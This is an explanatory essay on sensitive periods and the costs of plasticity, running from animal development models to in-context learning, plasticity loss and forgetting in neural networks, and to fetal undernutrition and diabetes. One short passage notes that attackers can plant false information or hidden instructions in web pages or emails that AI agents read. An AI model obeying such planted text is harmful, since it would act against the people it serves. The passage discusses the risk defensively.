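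*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes Frankenhuis and Panchanathan's first model, from 2011, in which organisms chose between sampling a cue and building a step of their phenotype. Time spent sampling was therefore lost for building. In *The evolution of sensitive periods in a model of incremental development* (2016), Panchanathan and Frankenhuis let organisms do both in every period. Plasticity still usually started high and fell as organisms became more certain about their environment. When cues were reliable, it could fall to zero before development ended. Biologists call a sensitive period that ends this way a *critical period*.

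A simplified example shows why an organism can stop adjusting even when neither sampling cues nor staying plastic carries a penalty. Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely at first, the state never changes, and each of ten cues is right three times out of four. Each cue indicating danger then multiplies the odds of danger by three, and each cue indicating safety divides them by three. After six danger cues in a row, the odds are 729 to 1. If all four remaining cues indicated safety, the odds would still be 9 to 1 in favour of danger. The remaining cues should therefore not change how the organism develops, so it may as well ignore them.

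More reliable cues are more likely to agree, so the period closes sooner. If each cue is right with probability 0.95, the first six all agree 74 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.55. (When the two states are equally common, these probabilities correspond to cue validities, v, of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.) The period can also close at different ages in individuals following the same policy, because one receives consistent cues while another receives a mixture.

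*Age-dependent declines in plasticity as the 'default option' for behavioral development (2015)* describes a Bayesian model in which the effect of a given experience almost always declines with age, even though the model doesn't assume that bodies take time to build. An old animal that ignores new evidence may therefore still be able to change, but already have good reason to be sure. This explains why plasticity declines in a stable world, where early evidence stays relevant, but not why an organism would commit early in a world that keeps changing.

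### When the best information comes later

Sensitive periods don't always come at the start of development. In *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021) kept the environment stable but let the reliability of cues change over 20 periods of development. They compared three patterns with the same average reliability: the probability that a cue was right rose from 0.55 to 0.95, fell from 0.95 to 0.55, or rose and then fell.

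They measured plasticity with simulated twins. Two identical organisms received the same cues until a certain age, after which one received the opposite of each cue the other got. The more the twins differed as adults, the more plastic they had been when they were separated.

When cues became less reliable with age, plasticity was highest at the start of development, but when they became more reliable, it could peak about halfway through. It didn't peak at the end, when cues were most reliable, because by then some organisms had received enough consistent evidence to be confident.

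However, the mid-development peak appeared only in proportional plasticity, which measures how different separated twins become relative to how different they could become in the time left. Twins separated with 4 of the 20 periods left can become only a fifth as different as twins separated at birth. If they become as different as that time allows, their absolute plasticity is 0.2 but their proportional plasticity is 1. Early experience always had the largest absolute effect on the adult, because the organism had more time left to respond to it. A parent who wants to know which years shape a child most and a neuroscientist who wants to know when the brain is most responsive could therefore get different answers from the same data.

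### When the world keeps changing

In the 2022 model, Walasek and colleagues let the environment change during development. It had two states and a fixed probability of switching between them in each period. The organism developed for 10 periods, then spent 1, 5 or 20 periods as an adult, when it could no longer change its body. The model penalized developmental steps that suited the wrong state.

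Suppose the danger in the earlier example can come and go. The state has a one-in-four chance of switching each period, which gives a persistence, r, of 0.5, and cues are still right three times out of four. An organism can then never be more than 87 per cent sure of danger, however many danger cues it receives in a row, because the state may have just switched. One safety cue lowers that estimate to 42 per cent, and the organism should start building for safety. If r is 0.8, the limit is 95 per cent and it takes two safety cues in a row before the organism should build for safety. When the state couldn't change, it took seven safety cues to outweigh six danger cues. Old evidence counts for less in a changing world, so an organism can't accumulate enough of it to make new evidence permanently irrelevant.

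Walasek and colleagues found that wherever plasticity evolved, it never fell to zero before development ended. When r was 0.2 or 0.5, plasticity peaked towards the end of development because the latest cues best predicted adult conditions. When r was 0.8, it could peak at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, depending on how reliable the cues were and how long adulthood lasted.

In some conditions plasticity didn't evolve. If one state was more common and adulthood lasted 20 periods, the best policy was to ignore cues and develop for the common state. Nettle and colleagues' model of human childhood gave a similar result. Ignoring cues was also best if one state was more common and cues were right only 55 per cent of the time.

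The result that plasticity never disappears during development depends on the assumption that gathering cues and maintaining plasticity don't reduce fitness. If maintaining plasticity slightly reduced fitness, organisms could stop adjusting early when the last few cues hardly improve their match to the environment, though measurements suggest that this reduction is often small. The model also assumes that adults can't change, so plasticity ends at maturity. It therefore explains when a growing organism should respond most to its surroundings, but not why it should ever finish growing. Explaining that still requires a limit, such as a shell that can't be remade.

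In an earlier model by Fischer and colleagues, organisms lived in a fluctuating environment, could reverse any change at some loss of fitness, and gained fitness throughout life instead of only in adulthood. Plasticity sometimes peaked shortly after the start of life, once organisms had gathered enough cues to justify a change despite that loss, but it never peaked at the end.

### Do real animals follow the models?

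*The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny* (Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, 2024), a review, compares four models that produce later sensitive periods with studies of people and other animals. In the models, plasticity peaks later if organisms become less certain as they grow, if cues improve, or if conditions change often. Most of the mammal examples involve social behaviour in adolescence. For instance, whether guinea pigs live in pairs or in colonies during adolescence affects their adult stress and aggression more than their housing at other ages does. Their wild relatives live in populations whose size changes greatly from year to year, so a young animal may learn little about its future rivals until it is nearly grown.

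Invertebrates provide examples outside social life. Water fleas of the species *Daphnia magna* matured at a much smaller size if they smelled predators in the stage just before reproduction than if they smelled them earlier or not at all. Maturing small may let a flea release its young before a predator eats it. The evidence from freshwater snails is weaker. Snails exposed to predator cues late in development had the most crush-resistant shells, but the difference from snails exposed at other ages was not statistically significant.

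Researchers raised genetically identical Amazon mollies, fish that reproduce by cloning, in nearly identical, safe tanks and found that their plasticity rose during the first weeks of life. The models had seemed to predict that it would be highest at the start. The researchers suggested that the fish had inherited an expectation of danger, so the safe tanks made them less certain at first. This explanation fits the models, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and an unmeasured inherited expectation could explain many different patterns.

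Walasek and colleagues also chose examples that matched the models' explanations, so their review shows that the explanations are plausible but doesn't test them against the alternatives. Few of the studies measured how reliable the relevant cues were or how quickly conditions changed while the species was evolving.

At the time of the review, nobody had experimentally evolved a sensitive period. Dunlap and Stephens had come fairly close with fruit flies. Their flies evolved to learn where to lay their eggs when the environment changed predictably between generations, but not when it was stable and the cues were unreliable. But each fly received its cue at only one age, so the experiment couldn't show when in life learning should matter most. In *Haldane Prize 2025*, Walasek describes plans to evolve invertebrates in changing environments and see whether later sensitive periods appear.

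## What does adaptability cost an AI system?

A language model can adjust to new conditions through in-context learning or further training of its weights. Researchers can measure some of the drawbacks of each more directly than biologists can measure those of plasticity in animals. Researchers can choose how long conditions persist in an artificial world, train hundreds of networks in it, and check which kind of adjustment each network relies on.

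### Prompt or weights?

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) ran this experiment on Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They compare in-context learning to plasticity, and training to genetic evolution rather than to an individual's development. Biological theory then predicts that a network trained in a stable environment will store answers in its weights, while one trained in a changeable environment with reliable cues will take them from the prompt.

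In the first task, each prompt gave the network ten points from a sine curve, and the network had to predict the curve's height at another position. The researchers made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the ten heights. They controlled stability with a number, α, between 0 and 1. At each training step, the curve's amplitude and phase were α times their previous values plus (1 − α) times freshly drawn ones. The curve was unrelated to the previous one when α was 0 and never changed when α was 1.

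The second task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Every character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, then a drawing of one of them, and the network had to give that character's label. It could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. Each label in the prompt was correct with probability ρ, and each character's hidden label stayed the same from one training step to the next with probability γ. Since the two labels are equally common, cue validity (v) is 2ρ − 1 and persistence (r) is 2γ − 1.

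To find out what a network relied on, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts that conflicted with its training. They labelled the examples according to a new, unrelated curve or set of labels, then compared the network's answer with the answer the prompt implied and the one the current training world implied. The score was

S = E_weights / (E_prompt + E_weights)

where E_prompt is the error measured against the prompt's answer and E_weights is the error measured against the training world's answer. A score near 1 means that the network follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means that it ignores it.

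After 50,000 training steps, the results mostly matched the theory. On the curves, networks trained with α close to 1 relied almost entirely on their weights, while those trained in changeable worlds relied on the prompt if its examples were accurate. On the characters, the reliability of the prompt's labels mattered most when persistence was below about 0.95. As persistence approached 1, the networks generally relied on their weights instead.

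The formula v × r^k helps to explain that threshold. Each training step used 128 prompts, so a question about a given character came up about once every 13 steps. With a persistence of 0.95, the correlation between the character's label 13 steps ago and its current label is only 0.51. A prompt label that is right 90 per cent of the time has a validity of 0.8, so it is a much better guide than memory. With a persistence of 0.999, the correlation between the old and current labels is 0.99, and memory can be the better guide.

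In the curve task, a higher α slows change and also makes the curves more alike, because the rule for updating them, unlike Nettle and colleagues' model of childhood, doesn't keep the overall spread of conditions constant. At α = 0.8, the curves' amplitude and phase eventually vary only a third as much as at α = 0. The networks may therefore have stored a typical curve partly because the curves varied less, and not only because they changed more slowly. The character task avoids this problem because about half the labels are 1 at any level of persistence.

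The networks were small, with four layers, and both tasks are far simpler than language. Ordinary text mixes facts that never change with facts that change every week, so a language model doesn't have to use one strategy for everything. But the test prompts in effect described a new world, and networks trained in stable worlds answered as if nothing had changed. This suggests that a deployed language model might similarly fail to use a correction it needed if its training prompts rarely added anything useful.

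### The easier strategy comes first

The networks departed from the theory in one condition, where they kept copying from the prompt even though the characters' labels never changed and the prompt's labels were always right. Biologists would expect plasticity to disappear in such a stable environment if it had maintenance costs of the kind DeWitt, Sih and Wilson list. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may have almost no maintenance cost in a Transformer, or that the labels may be too hard to memorise.

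The first explanation is plausible because of how Transformers work. A water flea could save resources by not making the receptors it needs to smell midges, but a Transformer processes the whole prompt even when its answer doesn't depend on it. These networks were also trained only to reduce their errors. Copying perfect labels produces no errors, so memorising could not have reduced them further.

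To test the second explanation, the researchers measured how hard each strategy was to learn. They trained networks in worlds that strongly favoured one strategy and added up their errors throughout training. On the characters, copying was easier because it only requires matching the question to one of two examples, whereas memorising requires learning 1,623 labels. On the curves, storing one curve was easier than learning a general method for fitting a new curve to ten points.

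The networks adopted the easier strategy first and sometimes changed later. On characters with permanent labels, they relied on the prompt early in training and gradually moved to their weights. On curves with α = 0.8, they moved from weights to prompt. Ku and colleagues compare the move from prompt to weights to *genetic assimilation*, which Conrad Waddington demonstrated in fruit flies in 1953. Heat shocks made some of his pupae develop wings without a cross-vein. After he selectively bred those flies, the trait appeared without the heat.

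The researchers then made memorising easier by cutting the characters from 1,623 to 100, with a persistence of 0.999 and prompt labels that were right 95 per cent of the time. Networks trained on the full set relied more on the prompt throughout training, while those trained on 100 characters first relied on their weights, with scores below 0.2, and later switched to the prompt.

A larger vocabulary adds to the lag because the network takes longer to memorise each label. Suppose a network has to be asked about a character 100 times (an invented figure) before it memorises the label. With 1,623 characters this takes about 1,270 steps, and a persistence of 0.999 leaves a correlation of only 0.28 between the first label it saw and the current one. With 100 characters it takes 78 steps, which leaves a correlation of 0.92. This doesn't explain why the networks later switched to using the prompt.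 They may have switched because the researchers gradually lowered the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, so the networks took increasingly long to relearn labels that had changed.

The difficulty of acquiring a strategy is different from the burden of keeping it. The nearest biological counterpart to the difficulty of acquiring one is the difficulty of evolving plasticity. Biologists can hardly measure this because they see only the lineages that succeeded, but researchers can watch the whole process in neural networks.

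### Too little time to learn

Adaptability is also useless to an agent that has no time to benefit from what it learns. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied this with a gambling machine that has two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a random amount whose average, μ, differs from one lifetime to the next. The researchers drew μ from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p, so the uncertain arm is usually worse but sometimes better. An agent has T pulls in its lifetime. If it spends the first n of them trying the uncertain arm, its expected total is

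−n + (T − n) × (average of μ when the agent goes on to choose that arm, counting 0 when it doesn't)

The first term is the expected loss from exploring, and the second is the benefit of using what the agent learns. In the simplest case, rewards from the uncertain arm don't vary within a lifetime, so one pull reveals μ exactly. The table shows how long a lifetime must be for that pull to be worthwhile.

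| Variation between lifetimes (σ_p) | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Average gain per later pull | Shortest lifetime in which to try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 pulls |

If the rewards also vary from pull to pull, the agent needs more trials and a longer lifetime. An agent may therefore do best with a fixed habit, even when adapting would be very useful, because it would learn what to do too late.

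Lange and Sprekeler then trained networks on this problem to see whether they would find the best strategy. Each network's weights stayed fixed within a lifetime, so it could adapt only by carrying information forward in its internal activity, much as a language model uses its prompt. In 400 networks trained under different conditions, the amount of exploration broadly matched the theory. The researchers also trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points, under conditions where learning was only slightly better than not learning. Some of these networks explored and learned, while others never tried the uncertain arm, so training runs with the same data and design can produce either an adaptable agent or an inflexible one.

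A second experiment used a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, while the medium and large ones moved between lifetimes. Agents trained for short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time, while agents trained for longer lifetimes searched for the others. When the researchers changed the length of a lifetime after training, performance fell, and it fell further the more the new length differed from the old one. The mismatch was in the time available, not in the maze. An AI agent trained only on short tasks might similarly settle for an easy, mediocre solution on a long one.

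The wasted pulls are much like the cost of gathering information on the biologists' list.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Changing the weights avoids some of these problems, because the network keeps what it learns. But a network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this loss using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained networks to distinguish two kinds of object, then two others, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks did not get harder on average. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of test pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse.

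In another test, the researchers taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while continuing to train it on the old ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same objects, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Loss of plasticity was more severe in a simulated ant learning to walk. Under a standard training method, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, even though its surroundings had not changed.

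In the biological models of sensitive periods, an organism stops responding because it has good reason to be sure of its surroundings. That can't explain the ImageNet result, because learning to tell cats from houses doesn't justify certainty about stop signs and school buses. The decline looks more like deterioration, since many of the networks' units became almost inactive in the 100-object and ant experiments. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented it by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, so long training doesn't have to cause a loss of plasticity.

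Until recently, it was unclear whether plasticity loss matters for language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained Transformers of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, spending 5 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) on each turn. After each cycle of eight, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, a ninth language. They used a copy, which they then discarded, so that the test would not affect the original.

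Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest did so from the second cycle, while larger models first got better and declined later. The researchers fitted the onset with the formula

number of 5-billion-token turns = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77 per cent. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens. Developers already train small models for longer than that, since Llama-3-8B saw 15 trillion. But this prediction extends the formula to a model more than twenty times larger than any in the experiment, and the measured effects were small, typically a change of a per cent or so in the learning score.

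Three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so the decline did not depend on sudden changes of language. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found more inactive units and larger weights in many of the networks, but neither consistently matched the timing of the decline, and the cause of the decline remains unknown.

### How lasting is early training?

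Kittens that grow up with one eye covered can have poor vision in that eye for life, even after the cover comes off. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in networks that classify small photographs. They blurred the photographs at the start of training, then trained each network on clear ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate could be three times as high as normal. In a separate test with a temporary blur, networks were most sensitive to it about 30 passes into training.

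Other early problems did little lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures recovered quickly once the researchers turned the pictures the right way up. Pure random noise did less damage than blur, probably because blur teaches a network that real pictures contain no fine detail, while noise teaches it nothing about them. Similarly, raising animals in complete darkness can delay the critical period and do less harm than distorted vision. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports similar effects in much simpler networks, so the effects don't require anything like a brain's chemistry.

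The critical period in networks may largely result from how developers train them. Developers commonly start with a high learning rate and lower it over time. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that fell by 3 per cent after every pass. After 140 blurred passes, the rate was only 1.4 per cent of its initial value, so the network could make only very small adjustments when training on clear pictures began. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value, the lasting harm almost disappeared.

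This isn't conclusive, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate. But a constant rate can still be too low for recovery, and in Pawlak's experiments networks recovered better when the rate was higher after the blur. Unlike an animal's sensitive period, one created by a falling learning rate is imposed by developers, who can reopen it by raising the rate if they know that something went wrong. When Pawlak blurred only some kinds of object, overall accuracy could stay high while the network confused those objects with others. Resetting the learning rate may also be less suitable in such cases, because it changes the rest of the network too.

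Early training can also leave traces without reducing the ability to learn. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate international adoption. In one example, a network switched from German to French lost almost all its German but became as good at French as one trained only on French. Yet networks trained this way relearned their lost language 14 per cent faster than networks learning it for the first time. The traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, and replacing those layers removed the advantage.

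For written language, early training often helps later learning. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) cites work in which models learned a second language better after training on a first, whereas people find a second language harder the later they start. Later data can undo the benefit of good early training, as in Park and colleagues' texture experiments. The effects of early training thus depend on what a network learns first, what it is trained on later, and how plastic it remains.

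### New skills at the expense of old ones

A network that learns new things easily may also lose what it learned before. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. *Pre-training* on a large amount of text gives it broad abilities, and *fine-tuning* on a smaller set of examples teaches it a more specific skill, such as following instructions. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and it differs from loss of plasticity, in which a network struggles to learn something new.

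An average score can hide forgetting. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 72 afterwards, it may have lost ten correct answers and gained twelve. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts losses and gains separately. Forgetting also extends beyond facts. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 80 billion parameters and found marked changes in their robustness and default behaviour.

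Forgetting resembles the harmful side effects of plasticity genes on the biologists' list, because in both cases one component serves several purposes and changing it for one can harm another. But developers can save a model's old weights and restore them if fine-tuning goes wrong, and animals have no equivalent.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3 per cent worse on a test of instruction following and about 2 per cent worse on reasoning questions. The researchers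 call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They did not find it in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Longer pre-training thus makes a model both better and more fragile, and beyond some point the extra fragility outweighs the improvement.

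Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain this fragility with an approximation:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × sharpness

The distance is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and the *sharpness* is how steeply the model's error rises as the weights move in that direction. Doubling the distance quadruples the forgetting, while doubling the sharpness doubles it. The approximation holds only for small changes to the weights.

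As with critical periods, the learning rate may explain much of the effect. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured a proxy for sharpness during the pre-training of five language models. For two of the models, developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it near the end. In both, sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This timing is strong evidence that the learning rate matters, though Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate fully in every run of their small models and still found more fragility after longer training, so the number of tokens seems to matter too.

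Researchers disagree about how to describe an overtrained model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, while Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. The first group measured how quickly a model learned a new language, and the second measured how much a model lost while learning something else, so both could be right about what they measured. Either problem is a nuisance for a developer who wants a model to learn a new skill and keep its old ones.

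Keeping a model adaptable can weaken its initial performance and require more computation. Watts and colleagues trained models with a method that favours weights which still perform well after small changes. With this method, models with 60 million parameters forgot 80 per cent less after learning to write code. But they were often slightly worse at predicting text before fine-tuning, and the method roughly doubles the computation in each training step. This is the closest parallel in AI to the maintenance cost of plasticity, because the model performs slightly worse at first but adjusts better later. Developers can limit the extra computation by using the method only near the end of pre-training. When Watts and colleagues did so with a billion-parameter model, it forgot 31 per cent less after learning mathematics.

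How much fine-tuning harms a model also depends on the method. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less harm from overtraining when developers change gradually from the old training data to the new, or keep mixing in some of the old. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares fine-tuning on prepared examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers it produces itself. Reinforcement learning taught the new task about equally well and preserved old abilities better, because it tended to find solutions closer to the model's existing behaviour.

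If a model has become hard to adapt, its developers can retrain it from scratch, an option that no grown animal has. *FIRE* (2026) found that erasing all of a language model's weights was worse than continuing to train it after it had lost some plasticity, because the erased knowledge was worth more than the recovered ability to learn. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that the better choice depends on how much more training is planned. Continuing from the old model worked better when little further training was done, but starting from scratch eventually overtook it.

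### Adjusting during use

In-context learning avoids forgetting because it leaves the weights alone, but the model has to process the same information again each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each question to a company's model comes with 10,000 tokens of notes about its products, and that training the notes into the weights would take as much computation as reading 100 million tokens. Beyond 10,000 questions, training takes less computation than rereading the notes. If the products change after 2,000 questions, using notes takes less, and the company can edit them without retraining the model. In-weight learning is therefore more efficient when conditions persist, as biological theory also predicts for fixed traits. Developers can reduce the repeated work by storing partly processed prompts.

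Long prompts also need disproportionately more computation. A standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a 1,000-token prompt needs about half a million comparisons in each layer, while a 100,000-token prompt needs about 5 billion. This computation resembles the energy an animal uses for sensing and learning, except that an animal usually keeps what it has learned.

Reading a long prompt delays the first word of a model's answer, and looking things up or working through a problem in writing delays it further. Delay also limits plasticity in organisms, but a model's delay is usually seconds or minutes rather than weeks, so it matters mainly when someone needs an immediate response.

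A model that adjusts to its prompt can also adjust to errors in it. If 5 per cent of the prompt's labels in the character task were wrong, a network that always copied them would be wrong 5 per cent of the time, even if the true labels never changed. Unreliable information similarly limits plasticity in biology.

People can also plant false information or hidden instructions in web pages or emails that an AI agent may read. DeWitt, Sih and Wilson's list doesn't include deliberate deception, although it occurs in nature, as when an anglerfish attracts prey with a lure. Cue validity is a poor guide here because it is an average over past cues. A source that has been right 99 times in 100 may still be dangerous if an attacker chooses when it is wrong.

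A model could avoid this danger by ignoring its prompt, but then nobody could correct its outdated knowledge during use. Ku and colleagues' score can't distinguish a network that accepts a useful correction from one that is easy to deceive, since both follow a prompt that contradicts their training. To tell the two apart, a test would have to vary where the prompt's information came from and whether it was true.

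## Do mismatches cause disease in people?

Most of the interest in developmental mismatch comes from medicine. Type 2 diabetes develops when the body can't make enough insulin, the hormone that clears glucose from the blood, to meet its needs. It usually appears in middle age and is commonly attributed to genes and adult habits. Some researchers trace part of the risk to a shortage of food before birth, some fifty years earlier. They think the shortage prepared the body for a life of scarce food, but food turned out not to be scarce.

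### The Hertfordshire babies

The idea began with records from the English county of Hertfordshire, where all babies were weighed at birth and at one year from 1911. The epidemiologist David Barker and colleagues followed up 5,654 of the boys and found that death rates from heart disease differed about threefold and were highest among those who had been lightest at both ages.

Hales, Barker and colleagues (1991), in *Fetal and infant growth and impaired glucose tolerance at age 64*, then looked for diabetes in 468 men who still lived in the area. Most of them agreed to drink 75 grams of glucose. A high level of glucose in the blood two hours later is a sign of diabetes or of a milder problem called impaired glucose tolerance. Hales and Barker (1992), in *Type 2 (non-insulin-dependent) diabetes mellitus*, report that 40 per cent of men who had weighed 2.5 kg or less at birth had a high level,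 compared with 14 per cent of those who had weighed over 4.3 kg. The contrast was almost the same between the men who had been lightest at one year (43 per cent, or 10 of 23) and those who had been heaviest (13 per cent, or 3 of 24). The groups at the extremes were tiny, but the risk fell steadily across the whole range of weights, and the men's current weight did not explain the trend.

In the same 1992 article, Hales and Barker proposed the *thrifty phenotype hypothesis*. It holds that poor nutrition before birth and in infancy forces the body to use nutrients sparingly, which permanently impairs its supply of insulin and makes diabetes more likely. James Neel's 1962 *thrifty gene hypothesis* holds that natural selection spread genes that help people survive famines but make them diabetic when food is plentiful, so it doesn't require anyone to have been undernourished early in their own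 life.

### From a hungry foetus to a diabetic adult

The proposed mechanism starts with amino acids, the building blocks of protein. Until late in pregnancy, they stimulate the growth of the pancreas's insulin-making beta cells more than glucose does. Insulin drives the growth of the foetus. A foetus short of amino acids therefore makes less insulin and grows less. It may also protect its brain at the expense of other organs. In Preston, one group of adults with high blood pressure had been short at birth for the size of their heads.

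The shortage has lasting effects because most cell division happens early. Hales and Barker cite an estimate that a fertilised egg goes through about 42 rounds of division to become a full-term baby, and only about five more after that. A one-year-old already has at least half of its adult number of beta cells. Rats underfed when young still had low insulin after they returned to a normal diet. In rats, protein shortage also reduced the blood supply to insulin-producing tissue even more than it reduced the number of beta cells, so the remaining cells may have worked badly.

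People can have problems controlling their blood sugar without losing most of their beta cells. Among 28 people who had donated half of their pancreas for transplant, the early insulin response roughly halved and seven developed severely abnormal glucose tolerance.

The last step in Hales and Barker's account is a sudden move to rich food. They argue that someone who stays undernourished needs little insulin, so even a weak pancreas can make enough, but rich food raises the need beyond what it can supply. They point to Ethiopian Jews who moved to Israel, among whom diabetes was common even in young adults, and to the Pacific island of Nauru. People there went hungry before and during the Second World War, grew rich from phosphate mining and then had an epidemic of diabetes. A later survey on Nauru found that diabetes had fallen dramatically, although obesity and exercise had not improved.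 Hales and Barker attribute the fall to the better food that mothers and infants had after the war.

Going from scarcity before birth to plenty afterwards can cause disease even if the foetus forecasts nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-fed foetus grows a pancreas that can supply 100 units of insulin a day and a hungry one grows a pancreas that can supply 60. A lean adult diet needs 50 units and a rich one needs 80. Both adults stay healthy on the lean diet, but on the rich diet the one who went hungry before birth becomes diabetic. The disease appears only in people who go from scarcity to plenty, as it would after a failed forecast, but the smaller pancreas gives no advantage on any diet.

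To show that people forecast, researchers would have to find that those with a hungry start do *better* than well-fed ones when food stays scarce, which is the crossed test that biologists use on animals. The Hertfordshire data give no hint of this. Average glucose after the drink was lowest, at 5.8 millimoles per litre, in lean men who had been heavy at one year, and highest, at 7.7, in heavy men who had been light at one year. Hales and Barker describe the effects of poor early growth and adult obesity as adding together. If so, men who had been light infants had higher glucose even when they stayed lean. (Leanness is only a rough stand-in for scarce food, though.)

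### How thrift became a forecast

*Developmental plasticity research in evolution and human health*, a reply to critics by the same researchers as *Developmental plasticity*, points out that the hypothesis was originally about survival. It held that the foetus diverted resources to staying alive, even if its pancreas suffered. Only later versions added the idea that the foetus forecasts its future environment.

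The biologist Patrick Bateson proposed that a foetus receives a "weather forecast" through its mother's nutrition and prepares for poor conditions by developing a smaller body and a slower metabolism (described in Wells, 2007, *Environmental Quality, Developmental Plasticity and the Thrifty Phenotype*). Gluckman and Hanson built on this idea in *Predictive adaptive responses and human evolution*. Other researchers soon applied their theory to the age at which girls start menstruating, the suppression of ovarian function and even the causes of Down syndrome. Rickard and Lummaa (2007) complained of a notable lack of direct tests.

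If small babies are preparing for scarcity, large babies should be badly prepared for it. Bateson offered two observations in support. Smaller men seemed more likely to survive imprisonment during the Second World War, and larger babies seemed more likely to develop rickets during famine in Ethiopia. Both are relevant because they concern hard times, but the first is anecdotal, and small men need less food regardless of why they are small.

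### Two wartime famines

Researchers often treat two famines of the Second World War as a natural experiment. In the western Netherlands, German authorities cut off food from November 1944 in reprisal for a railway strike, and supplies recovered after the war ended. In Leningrad, hunger lasted much longer and continued after the siege. The Dutch figures below for rations and deaths come from *Hunger Whilst "In Utero" Programming Adult Osteoporosis*, and the Dutch birth weights come from *Long term mortality after severe starvation during the siege of Leningrad*. Most of the Leningrad figures come from *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*.

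| | Western Netherlands | Leningrad |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About six months | 872 days, from September 1941 |
| Lowest daily food supply | About 400 kcal | About 300 kcal |
| Deaths | About 18,000 | 700,000 to 800,000, including war injuries |
| Fall in average birth weight | About 300 g | 500 to 600 g |
| Food in childhood | Adequate | Scarce |
| Glucose regulation in adults starved before birth | Worse than in others | No different |

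*Fetal programming and the Leningrad Siege study* (2001) compared 169 people who had starved before birth with 192 born in the city before the siege, who had starved as infants, and 188 born outside the besieged area. Average glucose was 5.2 millimoles per litre in people starved before birth and 5.3 in those starved as infants. Insulin and blood pressure did not differ either.

Supporters of the mismatch theory say that Dutch and Leningrad babies both prepared for scarcity, but only the Dutch babies went on to meet plenty. *Early-Life Nutritional Programming of Type 2 Diabetes* gives this as one possible explanation of the contrast. Recent reviews are often less carefully worded. *The Evolutionary Misfit*, from 2025, presents the Dutch famine as classic evidence of mismatch.

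But everyone in the Dutch comparison grew up with adequate food. Among people who later had enough to eat, those who starved before birth should be less healthy whether the cause is damage or a failed forecast, so the Dutch famine can't distinguish the two explanations. Leningrad is a better test because its children stayed hungry after birth, but researchers there found no harm rather than the benefit that a correct forecast should bring. The survivors also spent most of their adult lives after the worst hunger was over, so their conditions didn't closely match the forecast for long.

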